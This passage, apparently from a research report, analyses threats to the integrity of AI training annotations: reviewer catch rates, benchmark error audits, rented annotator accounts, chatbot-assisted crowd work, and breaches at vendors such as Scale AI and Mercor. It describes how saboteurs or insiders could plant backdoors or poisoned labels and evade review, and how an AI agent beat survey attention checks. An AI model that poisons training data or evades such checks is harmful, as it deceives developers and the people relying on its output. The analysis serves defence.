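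An attacker who can use the same critic may be able to plant errors that it misses. In OpenAI's experiment, testing bugs against the critic made them noticeably harder to find for both critics and the research team. A hostile expert could test errors against any public chatbot in the same way, so a critic that annotators cannot query would protect a developer better.

### The chance that an error survives

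If each reviewer catches 30% of planted errors and two reviewers work independently, one error gets past both with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Five errors in separate answers all get past them with probability $0.49^5$, or 2.8%. With $r$ reviewers who each catch a share $c$ of errors, the chance that all $n$ errors survive is

$$(1-c)^{rn}.$$

Many projects check only part of the work. When OpenAI's contractors rated critiques, a more experienced colleague rechecked a median of 14% of each contractor's tasks. If that colleague catches 30% of the errors in the tasks they check, each planted error has a 4.2% chance of being caught. The table gives the chance that nobody notices any of the planted errors.

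| Errors planted | One reviewer checks 14% of answers | One reviewer checks every answer | Two reviewers check every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 70% | 49% |
| 5 | 81% | 17% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 42% | 0.08% | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 1.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Wan and colleagues changed a model's behavior with 100 poisoned examples. An annotator who planted that many errors would almost certainly have at least one caught, even under light review. But even two reviewers who checked everything would miss about 49 of the 100, so the developer would have to recheck or discard the rest of the annotator's work.

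The table is based on the assumption that every bad answer contains an error a reviewer could recognize. A slanted but defensible answer, such as the political ones in the earlier poisoning studies, might not contain one.

It also assumes all errors are equally hard to find. If every reviewer catches the same three errors in ten and misses the other seven, the average catch rate is still 30%, but 70% of errors remain however many reviewers look. A saboteur who knew which errors were hard to see would plant only those.

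The rule for combining reviews matters too. Three reviewers let through 34% of single errors if one objection is enough to reject an answer, but 78% if rejection requires a majority, which is worse than using one reviewer.

### How often honest experts make mistakes

OpenAI used the strict rule, removing a task after one serious objection, to screen SWE-bench. In this test, AI systems fix real software problems, and hidden tests decide whether each fix works. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 developers examined 1,699 tasks, with three people on each, and the process removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI thought this was probably too many but accepted the loss to have more confidence in the 500 tasks it published.

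According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 published tasks that an AI model had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). At least 16% of all published tasks were therefore flawed, even though three reviewers had passed them.

OpenAI then recommended a different test, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which software flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher classed 200 of these as broken, while engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken. The agents may have missed flaws, or the engineers may have been too strict. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole set is broken. An independent audit, *SWE-bench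 Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the tasks could not be solved.

Experts in mathematics and science make similar mistakes. Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before publication, but in 2024 second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of these flags were valid and began a human review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that this review led to 135 problems being corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set.

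If the 2024 and 2026 reviews covered the same kinds of error, second reviewers in 2024 found only about one in eight errors. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI may have added problems between the two reviews and may have counted smaller errors in 2026.

In 2025, the research laboratory FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam, another test written by specialists, with published research. It estimated that about 30% of the answers conflicted with the evidence.

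Most of these audits cover test questions rather than demonstrations, because developers publish their tests and rarely their training data. A closer parallel to annotation is the Immune Epitope Database, whose specialists copy experimental results from immunology papers into a standard format. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* examines 97 papers whose entries had been reviewed. Reviewers had found 192 problems, spread across 74% of the papers. Only 16 were typing errors or duplicates, and about half of the rest were major. This review takes up a significant part of the project's total effort.

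### Why a caught error says little about intent

If honest experts often make mistakes, finding one in someone's work is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose 30% of an honest expert's answers contain an error, and a saboteur's deliberate errors raise that share to 40%. Finding an error in one randomly chosen answer then raises the odds that its author is a saboteur by only a third. If one expert in 1,000 is a saboteur, the probability rises from 0.1% to about 0.13%.

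Reviewing more answers helps, but slowly. Reviewers who catch 30% of errors would find errors in 9% of the honest expert's reviewed answers and 12% of the saboteur's. Detecting that difference with the three-deviation test used earlier for agreement rates takes about 820 reviewed answers, which at three hours per answer is more than a year of full-time work for the saboteur. If honest experts made errors in only 5% of answers and the saboteur in 15%, about 150 reviewed answers would be enough.

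As with agreement rates, a skilled saboteur could still score better than a weak but honest specialist. A developer that dismissed everyone above a fixed error rate would also lose honest people who took on the hardest questions.

The content of the errors is better evidence of sabotage than their number, since planted errors might all favor the same drug or leave the same security hole. After catching one suspicious error, a developer could have a second expert read everything the first wrote on that subject. Even a repeated error might be an honest mistake that the first expert learned in training or took from an outdated textbook.

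### Remedies by field

Formal proof offers the strongest protection where it is possible. The author writes the proof in a language that a program can check, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the author's reasoning. People must still confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original question, because a saboteur could prove a slightly different theorem, but a reviewer can read a statement much faster than a long proof. Writing a formal proof takes extra work, and a developer that also wants a readable explanation still has to check that the explanation matches the proof.

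A computer can check the answers to some mathematical questions directly, without a formal proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems that accepts only those whose solutions a computer can verify, so nobody has to read each proof. A developer could restrict its demonstrations in the same way, though a model trained only on such problems would see few other kinds of mathematical writing.

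Tests catch only the faults that their author thought to look for. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, some tests rejected correct solutions and others passed incomplete ones. Weak tests were the problem engineers identified most often, in 9.4% of tasks, while the AI agents identified them in 4.1%. Weak tests are more useful to a saboteur than tests that reject correct solutions, because a program could pass them all and still contain a security hole. A developer therefore gains little if the person who writes the program also writes its tests.

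Medicine and law have no comparable automatic check. A developer can instead use blind duplicate work, where two experts answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. A planted wrong conclusion would match the second expert's only if that expert made the same mistake. This avoids the main weakness of review, which is that the reviewer reads a persuasive argument before forming an opinion.

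Having two experts answer every question is expensive. Two honest experts who are each right 80% of the time disagree on up to 36% of questions, so if a third expert settles the disputes, the developer pays for as many as 2.36 answers per question. The answers also need a short conclusion that can be compared, such as a diagnosis or whether a contract is valid. Comparing conclusions would miss a false detail in the explanation, such as a wrong drug dose that the second expert never mentioned.

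| Kind of demonstration | Most reliable check | What could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Formal proof | A formal statement that differs from the question |
| Mathematical answer | Computation | Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer |
| Program | Tests written by someone else, then a reviewer or AI critic | Faults that the tests do not cover |
| Medical or legal conclusion | Blind duplicate work | Shared mistakes and false details |
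| Long medical or legal explanation | Second expert with an AI critic | Errors that neither recognizes |

AI critics can help in every row, and they matter most where a vendor has no second expert. In those cases, though, nobody in the vendor's pool can judge whether the critic's objections are correct, so the developer would have to find an outside specialist or leave the answer out.

Developers could also plant errors themselves to find out how well their checks work. If reviewers caught 15 of 50 planted errors, the developer could estimate the catch rate at 30%, give or take about 13 percentage points. The planted errors should include subtle ones, since a test of only obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are.

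## Fraud and rented accounts on annotation platforms

Agreement and error rates are measured per account, and they describe a person only if one person holds the account and does the work. Vendors rarely publish how often this is not the case, so most measurements come from crowdsourcing sites, where people sign up to do small paid tasks and surveys.

### Workers who hide where they are

In the summer of 2018, researchers who ran surveys on Amazon's Mechanical Turk began to receive many nonsensical answers. Most came from people abroad who masked their location to take surveys reserved for Americans, though many researchers had suspected bots. Researchers then checked the internet addresses of nearly 25,000 respondents to 38 US-only surveys and found that about 20% of those who responded in summer and fall 2018 were abroad or using a masking service.

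Many of these people did poor work. In an August 2018 survey of 576 people, 24% of those using a masking service failed at least one quality check, for example by giving an age that did not match their birth year, compared with 3% of respondents with ordinary US addresses. The usual attention checks, a kind of gold question, caught only some of them. In a larger survey that September, 27% of respondents were abroad or masked, and removing people who failed attention checks lowered that share only to 17%. Screening by internet address worked better. In a trial that October, it turned away 85 of 406 people, and only one of them complained.

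The motive seems to have been money. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research about everything* (2018) linked the wave to Venezuela's economic collapse, when inflation was heading toward a million percent. Some Venezuelans were already earning a living by selling virtual goods from online games, and dollars from Mechanical Turk would have been just as attractive.

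Bots remained a popular explanation for bad survey data. A 2022 paper concluded that humans gave fewer than 3% of the responses in a Mechanical Turk sample. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey-recruitment company CloudResearch, disagreed, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. In studies between 2018 and 2023, his team showed problem respondents pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which is a "brinjal" in India. The respondents used the Indian name 96% of the time. The team also invited suspected bots to video interviews and found that they were people, and it came across Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. CloudResearch sells screened samples, so Litman has a commercial interest in the subject, but the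 video interviews are strong evidence that those respondents were human.

### Workers who use a chatbot

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar per summary to condense the abstracts of medical papers (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a classifier on older human summaries and on summaries by ChatGPT, then ran it on the 46 new ones. It labeled 21 (46%) as written by a chatbot at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 (33%) at a threshold of 98%. With so few summaries, the two confidence intervals together run from 20% to 61%. Keystroke records showed that workers typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human.

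A larger test followed in July on Prolific, a site that recruits people for research. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), 168 workers did the same task, and an estimated 33% to 35% of their summaries were written with a chatbot. The researchers then divided 720 other workers into nine groups to test ways of discouraging chatbot use. The estimate was 27.6% with no deterrent and 15.9% when the instructions told workers not to use a chatbot and the abstract appeared as an image, so that its text could not be copied. Asking workers to write in their own words made no significant difference. Of the 31 workers identified by strong evidence, such as an impossibly fast submission, only 11 admitted using a chatbot when asked afterwards.

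The chatbot summaries scored better on the paper's measure of quality, keeping 40% of the essential keywords compared with 31% for the human summaries. A reviewer who graded on content would probably have preferred them. They also resembled each other much more, which matters because latent-truth models treat matching answers as independent evidence.

These rates are three years old. Chatbots can now read images, so showing the text as a picture should deter fewer people. In a 2024 Prolific sample, 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open-ended question. Copying doesn't prove that someone used a chatbot, and in the July 2023 test, the classifier labeled 45% of the summaries by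 workers who had copied text as human-written.

Chatbots are very well suited to summarizing abstracts, so the rates may not carry over to other annotation tasks. Using a chatbot saves little time when comparing two short replies, but much more when writing a demonstration that would otherwise take hours.

### Software that answers by itself

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes a whole survey with no one at the computer. It invents a person with an age, income, education and home state, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates a human's pace and typing. Using OpenAI's o4-mini model, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question asked humans to type the number 17 and AI models to type the first digits of pi, and the program always typed 17. Westwood also showed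 that a user could instruct it to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

Westwood tested the program on his own surveys and did not enter it on a commercial platform as a paid worker. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that the result is therefore much weaker than it appears, because on a managed platform the program would also need a verified identity, a credible history and a device that behaved consistently from one survey to the next. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their letter, and two of the five signatories have worked for or advised Prolific. Their point about histories still matters for annotation, because sellers offer accounts that already have a history.

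Two 2026 studies looked for AI agents on real platforms and got very different results. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) developed tests that separated AI agents from people whose identity they had verified, then gave them to respondents on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% failed, depending on the platform. An early version of the paper reported failure rates of 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on Mechanical Turk. People who took the tests in person failed 2.4% of the time. If the tests catch every agent, correcting for this false-alarm rate lowers the Prolific figure to about 3.7% and the Mechanical Turk figure to about 38%.

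*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) reports far lower rates. The study recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 groups from ten platforms and used an automatic detector to look for signs that software was operating the browser. The detector flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer everywhere else. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. In a trial, it flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objects that outsiders can't examine the detector.

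The two studies probably measured different things. A browser check would miss a person who reads the question, asks a chatbot on a phone and types in the reply, while a test based on the answers might catch some of these people. The Prolific-funded researchers also recruited people with high approval ratings. Detector trials add uncertainty too, because a program designed to evade a particular check would do better than the agents the check's makers tested.

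Both studies found by far the most trouble on Mechanical Turk, but the flagged responses there were poor. Retraction Watch quotes the lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, who attributes them to the simple scripted bots that have existed for decades. When his team ran three chatbots on the same survey, the chatbots outperformed people on nearly every measure. A vendor that looks for bad work would therefore catch the old bots and miss the new agents. The differences in human response quality between types of platform were several times larger than any effect of agents or chatbot help.

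### The trade in annotator accounts

AI training companies pay more in some countries than in others, and they don't hire everywhere. This makes an account registered in a rich country worth money to people elsewhere. The research group AlgorithmWatch investigated the trade in these accounts, mainly at Outlier, the annotation platform owned by Scale AI. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, documents indicate that Google and Meta are among Outlier's clients. The Facebook groups that advertise Outlier accounts also advertise accounts at CrowdGen, Echolabs and Prolific.

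Some people sell verified accounts outright, while others keep the account and hire somebody abroad to do the work for a share of the pay. The investigators tried both sides of this market under false names. Posing as "Bartolome", a resident of Spain, they joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members run by someone with a Kenyan phone number. A man calling himself Felix asked for Bartolome's address and phone number to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Felix claimed to get ten such accounts a day ready for work. The investigators stopped when Outlier's system asked for a photo ID, so they didn't find out whether it would have approved the account.

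Bartolome then tried to buy an account from a seller called Rehan, who offered one that supposedly paid $35 an hour. The price was $70, payable through a cryptocurrency exchange. After the investigators paid, Rehan demanded another $30 for software, and they paid that too. He then asked for $50 more and never delivered the account.

The $70 price should probably have been a warning, because a real account paying $35 an hour would have earned that back in two hours, and few people would sell one so cheaply. Comparitech, a technology review site, found much higher prices in July 2019 when it examined more than 280 posts about accounts on the freelancing site Upwork. Sellers asked for an average of $1,330, and accounts marked as sold averaged about $610. Anyone could mark a post as sold, so even the lower figure may not reflect real payments. Sellers advertised each account's age, verification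 status and ratings from past clients, so buyers could pay extra for the reputation that screening is supposed to measure.

The investigators also posed as "Tudor" from Romania and advertised for people to work on Outlier accounts for 40% of the earnings. A man from India offered Tudor an Indian account for $25, a low price because wages there are low. Six people from Kenya wanted the work. One, Victor, said the Canadian owner of his current account gave him 50%. Another, Jonathan, showed images from an Italian account he said he had used. On an account paying $35 an hour, these shares would leave the worker with $14 to $17.50 and the owner, who does none of the work, with $17.50 to $21.

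A man called Mugo said he managed a team of workers with accounts in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Outlier had blocked 40 of them, and he could not work out how it was identifying them. This suggests that the platform's checks catch some rented accounts, although the workers Tudor spoke to all said they could get around its location blocking. These claims come from people who were looking for business. An American student in Germany who works for Outlier also said the company had begun banning significantly more people.

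These conversations show how the trade works, but not how common it is. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* provides the broadest count, finding at least 100 Facebook groups that offered access to AI training accounts, with more offers on WhatsApp and Telegram. This count can't be used to estimate the share of annotators involved, because some of the accounts were fake and a group could contain a thousand customers or just a few scammers with no customers.

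### Why people rent accounts

The simplest reason to rent or buy an account is pay, and another is that some platforms are closed to workers in certain countries. Remotasks, Outlier's sister company, operated in Kenya on a large scale until it shut down there in March 2024. Many people there knew how to do the work but could no longer get it under their own names, which may be why all six people who wanted Tudor's work were Kenyan. Most buyers of Upwork accounts appeared to come from China, Russia, India, Pakistan and several African countries, and wanted to get around regional limits or the approval process. Comparitech also cites a 2017 Kenyan newspaper article reporting that most people preferred to buy an online writing account because opening one was so competitive. A demanding entry test can therefore increase demand for accounts that have already passed it.

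Family members may take turns on one account, and delivery riders lend accounts to friends who can't legally work. In South America, people have sold valuable accounts to pay off debts. People can share or sell accounts in these ways without caring what an AI model learns.

Renters have a reason to be careful because they need to keep the account open. Victor told the investigators that what mattered was the quality of the work, because poor work gets accounts suspended. In the 2018 survey wave, by contrast, many masked respondents did poor work. If platforms suspend careless renters first, the remaining renters will be those whose work looks normal, and they would not be detected through agreement rates or reviewer tiers.

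### How the platforms responded

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were doing the work, and whether the trade in accounts could expose sensitive material. Outlier didn't answer directly. A spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification before getting work, and that the company monitors behavior for fraud, investigates flagged accounts and deactivates them where necessary. According to Business Insider, AI training companies prohibit the resale of accounts, and internal records show that Scale AI has fought this kind of fraud and restricted users from some countries. Such restrictions may keep out some fraud, but they also make accounts from countries that are still allowed more valuable.

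Facebook removed about 40 of the groups that Business Insider identified. Fortune (2025) also covered a report by the watchdog TTP on Facebook groups that rented and sold Uber and DoorDash driver accounts, some under names that openly advertised the trade. Meta, which owns Facebook, said it was reviewing the report and would remove anything that broke its rules, which forbid trading in personal information.

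Uber's experience is useful because its identity checks went further than those of most remote-work sites. Upwork and its competitors generally verified a person once, so a seller could pass the check and then hand over the account. Uber asked drivers at random for a new photograph of their face. In 2019 Comparitech expected this to make driver accounts less valuable, but six years later people were still renting them. Repeated checks make fraud harder because the account's owner has to be available whenever the platform asks, but an owner who collects half the wages has a good reason to stay available. Frequent checks also burden honest annotators.

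### What the developer no longer knows

If most renters want wages, a rented account is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose 5% of a pool of 10,000 accounts were rented and one renter in 1,000 was hostile. The pool would contain 500 rented accounts and, on average, 0.5 hostile renters. Closing all 500 would still remove an easy way for saboteurs to get in, but most of the people who lost their income would have done acceptable work.

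Rented accounts also weaken several safeguards even when nobody using them is hostile:

- Entry tests and checks of credentials describe the person who passed them, who may not be the person doing the work.
- An annotator dismissed for bad work can return on another account with a clean record.
- Redundant labeling relies on separate judgments, and two accounts with different names may be the same person.
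- A limit on how much work each account can do is no longer a limit on each person.

An account broker could coordinate an attack, since someone who manages 40 accounts can tell the people using them how to answer. In a pool of 1,000 accounts that share the work equally, 40 would supply 4% of the data, close to the 5% that several poisoning experiments used. In a pool of 10,000 they would supply only 0.4%, and there is no indication that Mugo's accounts were all on one project. The workers would also have to cooperate, or at least follow odd instructions without reporting them.

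The trade also undermines the advice to get comparisons and demonstrations from separate vendors. Accounts at several companies are for sale in the same groups, so one person or team could work for two vendors under different names. Neither vendor could discover this from its own records. The vendors would have to compare devices, payment details or writing style, and competitors may be reluctant to share this information.

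Preference data can be misleading even when it contains no errors. A developer that wants to know what Canadians consider polite may be paying a Kenyan working on a Canadian's account. The answers may be thoughtful and consistent, and a gold question about facts wouldn't reveal the substitution. The Indian-English picture test shows one way to detect it, but an annotator who knew about the test could learn the expected words.

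A government could also rent annotator accounts. Westwood warns that foreign states could use AI respondents to distort opinion polls, and a rented account would give a state's agent or program a real person's name and work history. AlgorithmWatch does not link any of the people it describes to a government, and their conversations were about pay, how to split it, and blocked accounts. But a state agent who did the work well and negotiated a share of the pay would have looked the same to the investigators, and probably to Outlier.

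## Breaches and failures at annotation vendors

A breach at an annotation vendor could affect far more data than a rented annotator account, which lets someone change only the work submitted through it. Vendors hold the project instructions, the gold questions and the finished labels of thousands of people. Most publicly known incidents at vendors were failures of confidentiality, in which someone saw data they shouldn't have. Poisoning a model requires a failure of integrity, in which someone alters data or adds false data.

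### Who can read or change the data

Large developers buy annotation from several companies at once, and some of those companies also work for the developers' competitors. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that in 2023 Google paid people at Appen and Accenture to rate the answers of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Google also bought work from Scale AI, which used annotators on Remotasks and Outlier. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that Meta also hires people through Outlier and another platform, Alignerr. Those contractors review chats in which users give their real names, phone numbers and email addresses.

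The companies seldom publish who has which permissions, so the table is inferred from the job that each party does.

| Link in the chain | Example | Can probably read | Can probably change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Google, Meta | Everything delivered | Instructions, and which data reach training |
| Vendor | Scale AI, Mercor | Instructions and all work on its own systems | Labels, gold answers and quality reports on its own systems |
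| Platform owned by the vendor | Remotasks, Outlier | Tasks and workers' records | Who gets which task |
| Recruiter | Crossing Hurdles | Applicants' details | Who applies, but not labels |
| Local subcontractor with its own staff | An outsourcing office | Tasks on its employees' screens | Its employees' answers, by telling them what to choose |
| Annotator | – | Assigned tasks | Their own answers |
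| Software supplier | LiteLLM, in the Mercor breach | Whatever its software can reach | The same, if its access allows changes |

A vendor's power over the labels depends mostly on whose platform the annotators use. On the developer's platform, each label goes directly to the developer, and the vendor can influence it only by hiring and instructing annotators. On the vendor's platform, a vendor employee could edit the labels between submission and delivery. Mercor's projects can also use Slack, Airtable and Notion, according to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*. Outside companies may therefore hold a project's instructions and discussions even when they don't hold its labels.

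One vendor employee with permission to edit the data could plant the kind of backdoor that would otherwise take about 16 busy annotators working together, and could target the most influential labels in the whole data set.

### Spam in Google's Bulba project

Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an investigation that the magazine *Inc.* published in 2025 into "Bulba", Scale AI's name for its work on Bard. Scale was supposed to staff a program called Bulba Experts with specialists in relevant fields. Internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 describe contributors flooding the program with "spam", including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by ChatGPT.

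The documents also record how Scale tried to stop it. Memos and guidelines called for rejecting or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect ChatGPT-written text.

A former contractor who had managed a review queue for Remotasks told *Inc.* that there were no background checks, that there were too few people to track down spammers, and that Scale's staff had moved 800 spammers into the queue at the same time. Other former contractors said that many spammers were paid anyway and that some who were caught hid their location to get back in. One contributor said the program had "no authentication at the beginning", according to ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025), a blog post that quotes the investigation. All of these people had left, and *Inc.* did not name them.

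Scale called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards detected and removed spam before anything went to customers. This does not contradict the documents, because a platform can receive a lot of spam and still deliver fairly clean data. For example, if 30% of submissions were spam and the filters removed 90% of it without removing any honest work, about 4% of the delivered data would still be spam. If they removed 99%, the figure would be about 0.4%.

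The spam therefore compromised work on Scale's platform, but there is no public evidence that it compromised the data Google used. Google would have had to compare the delivered work with independent answers to find out, and it has published no such comparison. Landymore wonders whether the spam explains the poor quality of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but gives no evidence of a link. The spammers apparently wanted money, but a saboteur could have passed the same weak checks and done careful work that supervisors, busy dealing with gibberish, would have had little reason to examine.

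### Open documents at Scale

In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale was managing projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open, a system contractors called "incredibly janky". TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that 85 documents were exposed, containing thousands of pages of instructions, training data and other project material. Some were marked confidential, and some could be edited by anyone who opened them. At least seven were confidential Google manuals that described Bard's weaknesses, such as trouble with complex questions, and told contractors how to deal with them.

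Some files listed the private email addresses of workers, including people suspected of cheating and others whom Scale had wrongly banned. Scale told Business Insider that it was investigating and had turned off public sharing of documents from the systems it managed.

Confidentiality clearly failed. The editing rights were potentially worse, because changing one line of a project's instructions could change the work of every annotator who followed them. If someone added a rule that answers criticizing a certain company are unhelpful, honest annotators would mark those answers down and agree with one another. Redundant labeling, agreement rates and latent-truth models would therefore fail to detect the change. Gold questions would reveal it only if they covered that company and nobody had rewritten the reference answers to match the new rule.

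The tampering would not be hard to find afterwards, however, because Google Docs keeps a history of edits and the developer could compare the vendor's instructions with its own copy. An annotator might also question an odd new rule, although one more change would be less surprising where guidelines change often, as a Project Lily reviewer complained they did. The reports about Scale describe files that strangers could have edited, but no cases in which they did.

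### The Mercor breach

Mercor's breach began with LiteLLM, a free third-party library that lets a program use more than 100 language models through one interface. In March 2026, attackers used a maintainer's stolen login to publish two malicious versions of it. According to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, the versions stayed online for about 40 minutes. The malware searched for cloud credentials, access keys and database passwords and sent them to the attackers.

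The stolen credentials probably explain how a 40-minute exposure led to a much longer intrusion. Mercor told affected workers in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), dated June 25, that the malware had let an intruder into some of the company's systems between March 24 and 30, and that the intruder had downloaded data, including personal information. It also wrote that it had "quickly detected and blocked" the activity.

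The amount of data stolen is disputed. A group called TeamPCP reportedly carried out the LiteLLM attack, but another gang, Lapsus$, claimed to have Mercor's files. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor's spokesperson did not immediately answer questions about it. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), a service that tracks cyberattacks, puts the claim at about four terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Criminals trying to sell or ransom data have a reason to exaggerate how much they have.

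TechCrunch examined a sample of the data allegedly stolen from Mercor, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. The sample referred to Slack data and included videos, apparently of conversations between Mercor's AI systems and its workers. Futurism concludes that the theft very likely exposed sensitive information about Mercor's customers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) goes further and treats the customers' training methods as exposed.

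After its investigation, Mercor gave a much milder account. It said the breach had affected sensitive information about only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and that it had no evidence of fraud using that information. Mercor (2026) also said the effect on customers was very limited because many of them operate on their own platforms, a reason that doesn't apply to the others. Google's security firm Mandiant helped with the investigation, but Mercor's public post is a summary that outsiders can't check against the evidence.

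Lawsuits followed within weeks, and PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reported at least seven class actions by April 23. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers, and that Mercor had shared contractor monitoring data with clients. Mercor strongly disputed what it called "speculative claims". If screenshots did leak, they may have exposed workers' own information and copies of clients' confidential work that the monitoring had created.

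One early suit against Mercor covered more than 40,000 people. That number is compatible with Mercor's "very limited subset", since 40,000 is 0.8% of five million. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing Mercor, describes another proposed class action, filed in federal court in Northern California on April 21. The complaints are allegations, and the firms that filed them have an interest in a large estimate of the harm.

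After the breach at Mercor, Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely and began its own investigation. OpenAI looked into whether the breach had exposed its training data but did not stop its current projects. By July, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*, Meta's work was still suspended, while OpenAI and Anthropic remained customers. Mercor's chief executive said that its annualized revenue had doubled to $2 billion in four months. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was telling investors it could raise money at twice its October valuation. Losing Meta's work evidently did not stop Mercor's growth, so the fear of losing a customer may be a weak incentive for vendors to spend more on security.

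### Whether the intruder could have changed labels

In its notice, Mercor reported that files were downloaded and did not mention altered files. This is weak evidence that the labels were untouched, because Mercor wrote the notice to tell workers about their personal information and would have had no reason to discuss customers' data. Whether the thief could also change the data depends on the permissions attached to the stolen password, and Mercor has not published those permissions.

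A week of write access would have been enough to do damage. It would cover about one delivery on a typical six-week contract with weekly deliveries, of the kind Lambert describes. If the six deliveries were the same size, an intruder would have to falsify 30% of one to control 5% of the total. A developer that relabeled a sample of that delivery would probably notice such a large change. The intruder could instead spread the changes over older files, but the developer would already have its own copies of those.

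Extortion is a more plausible motive for Lapsus$. A gang that plans to demand money for stolen files gains nothing by secretly changing preference labels, and doing so would make it more likely to be discovered while it was still copying the files. A search of news coverage and official notices up to early October 2026 found no reports of altered labels at Mercor or Scale.

Stolen files could still help someone corrupt the data later. Someone who knows a project's instructions can imitate a good annotator more easily, and leaked gold questions no longer catch bad annotators who have seen them. A developer whose vendor has been breached should therefore replace the gold questions, even if it has no reason to doubt the labels.

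### When outsourced workers leak or sell access

People with legitimate access can leak data without any outside intrusion. In December 2022, MIT Technology Review reported that annotators in Venezuela had posted images from inside people's homes to private social media groups in 2020. One showed a woman on the toilet. The images were taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaners, and iRobot had sent them to Scale AI for labeling to teach the robots to recognize objects.

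iRobot confirmed that the images came from its robots. It said that they were special development models that it never sold, and that the people who used them had agreed in writing to send it data, including video. It also said that it was ending its relationship with the company responsible for the leak. The annotators' job required them to look at the pictures, so no access control could have kept the images from them. iRobot could have blurred faces and bodies before sending the images out, or sent fewer of them. Only confidentiality failed in this case.

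In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that criminals had bribed contractors and employees in support roles outside the United States to copy customer information from its internal systems. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep the theft quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It estimated the cost of the incident at $180 million to $400 million, including repayments to customers whom the thieves tricked into sending them money.

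The stolen data covered about 69,000 people and included names, addresses and images of identity documents, but no passwords or private keys. Reuters reported that at least part of the leak involved an employee of the outsourcing company TaskUs in India, whom colleagues had caught photographing her work screen with her phone. TaskUs said it had dismissed two people who had illegally accessed a client's information. This was again a breach of confidentiality, and the reports do not describe any altered records.

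The case shows that criminals can find outsourced workers who will accept bribes, although these workers were support agents rather than annotators. Pay is low in some annotation work too. Popular Science reported that some Bard raters earned as little as $14 an hour, so a bribe of $1,000 would have equaled about 71 hours' wages. A bribed annotator can also corrupt data using only normal access, by choosing the wrong answer on an assigned task. A bribed support agent has to open records without a good reason, and Coinbase's security monitoring had detected some agents doing that months before the ransom demand.

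Data theft also tends to come to light eventually because thieves use what they steal. Coinbase received a ransom demand, and its customers received fraudulent calls. Mislabeled comparisons don't alert anyone in this way, so the absence of reported bribery in annotation is weaker evidence than the absence of reported data theft would be. However, an attacker who wanted to control 5% of the data would usually have to approach many annotators, any of whom could report it.

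### What official guidance asks for

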